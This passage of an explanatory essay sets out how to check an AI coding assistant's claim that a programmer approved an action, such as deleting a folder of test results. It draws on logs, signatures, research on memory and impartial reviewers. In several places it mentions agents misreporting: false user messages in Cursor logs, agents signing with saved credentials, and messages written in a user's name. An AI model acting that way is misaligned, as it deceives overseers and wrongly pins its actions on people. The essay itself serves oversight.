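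Better software could close these gaps, but it couldn't record people's thoughts. If the programmer mentions over lunch that the check is a nuisance, and a colleague types the request to turn it off, the log will show only the colleague's request. Records can also give people too much credit. Zindulka and colleagues cite studies of code repositories which found that people were often credited with writing snippets they had copied.

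A log can also be wrong about who typed something, as with the false user messages in Cursor. A signed approval is better evidence if only the person can produce the signature. It is much weaker evidence if an agent can sign with her saved credentials, or if the signature doesn't cover the exact list of changes she saw.

The colleague should open the original log himself instead of asking the assistant to quote from it, because an AI-written summary is not an independent record. He should also check that the entry was written at the time of the act, and by the software rather than the model.

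### Who should answer which part

Records are usually the best evidence of who acted and when, but the programmer is usually the best source on what she meant. A log may contain the words "clean this up", but she can explain whether she wanted the code simplified or removed. Her explanation still relies on memory, so it should carry more weight if she gave it before reading the assistant's version or if an old message supports it.

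When a person stands to gain credit or avoid blame for her work, someone else should decide what the evidence shows. This reviewer should be indifferent to the answer, but needn't be wiser or more honest than she is. The reviewer should read the log before the AI assistant's account, because they have no memory of the work to check a false story against. She should still give her own account, because she may know something about her intentions that isn't recorded anywhere.

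Nobody appears to have tested this division with AI claims. It follows from what software saves and from research on memory. Because it takes time, it makes sense only when a mistake would be serious.

### "You approved this deletion"

Suppose a team needs a folder of old test results in September and finds it gone. The assistant tells a colleague that the programmer approved the deletion on 4 March. The colleague can check this claim in the following order.

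| Step | What he does | Evidence with AI claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask first | Asks "What do you know about the old test results?" before mentioning the claim, and writes down the answer | None; inferred from experiments on witnesses |
| Open the record | Looks for the original request, the list of files it displayed, and the account and type of input that approved it | Dick and colleagues recorded agents' edits, but not approvals, and didn't test disputed claims |
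| Ask about the source | Asks whether she remembers approving it, read that she did, or only thinks she must have, with "I don't know" as an option | Zindulka and colleagues tested source questions after work with AI, but without a false claim |
| Allow for her error rate | Uses any earlier test with foils to judge how much a "yes" is worth | Zindulka and colleagues used foils, but nobody told participants that the foils were true |
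| Bring in someone else | Asks a person who can't be blamed to decide what the approval covered | None; inferred from the effects of self-interest |

He asks her before opening the record because its details could influence her answer as easily as details from the assistant could. If she had seen the date and the list of files first, she might later mistake them for her own memories.

Suppose an agent has deleted a user's folder of test results. The log might show that on 4 March the agent asked, "Shall I remove the temporary files?", and that somebody at her keyboard pressed "approve". If the request listed the folder, she approved its deletion, even if she didn't read the list or doesn't remember approving it. If it didn't, she approved the removal of temporary files but not of that folder. Asked "did you approve it?", she could honestly answer yes in either case, because she remembers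 pressing the button.

The log might also contain an approval that came from another program, or a message written in her name inside the agent's own turn. In that case, her "yes" in September would be weak evidence that she gave this approval, since she could be remembering one of the many others she gave that spring.

If the agent deleted the folder with a terminal command and nobody kept the log, the colleague has only her answers. Suppose she didn't mention the folder at first, and now says that she doesn't remember it but probably approved the deletion. Her answer tells him only that the claim that she approved it seems plausible to her. If there is a backup, he can restore the folder without knowing who approved the deletion. He should record the approval as unknown so that the next assistant to read the project's notes doesn't find her listed as the approver.
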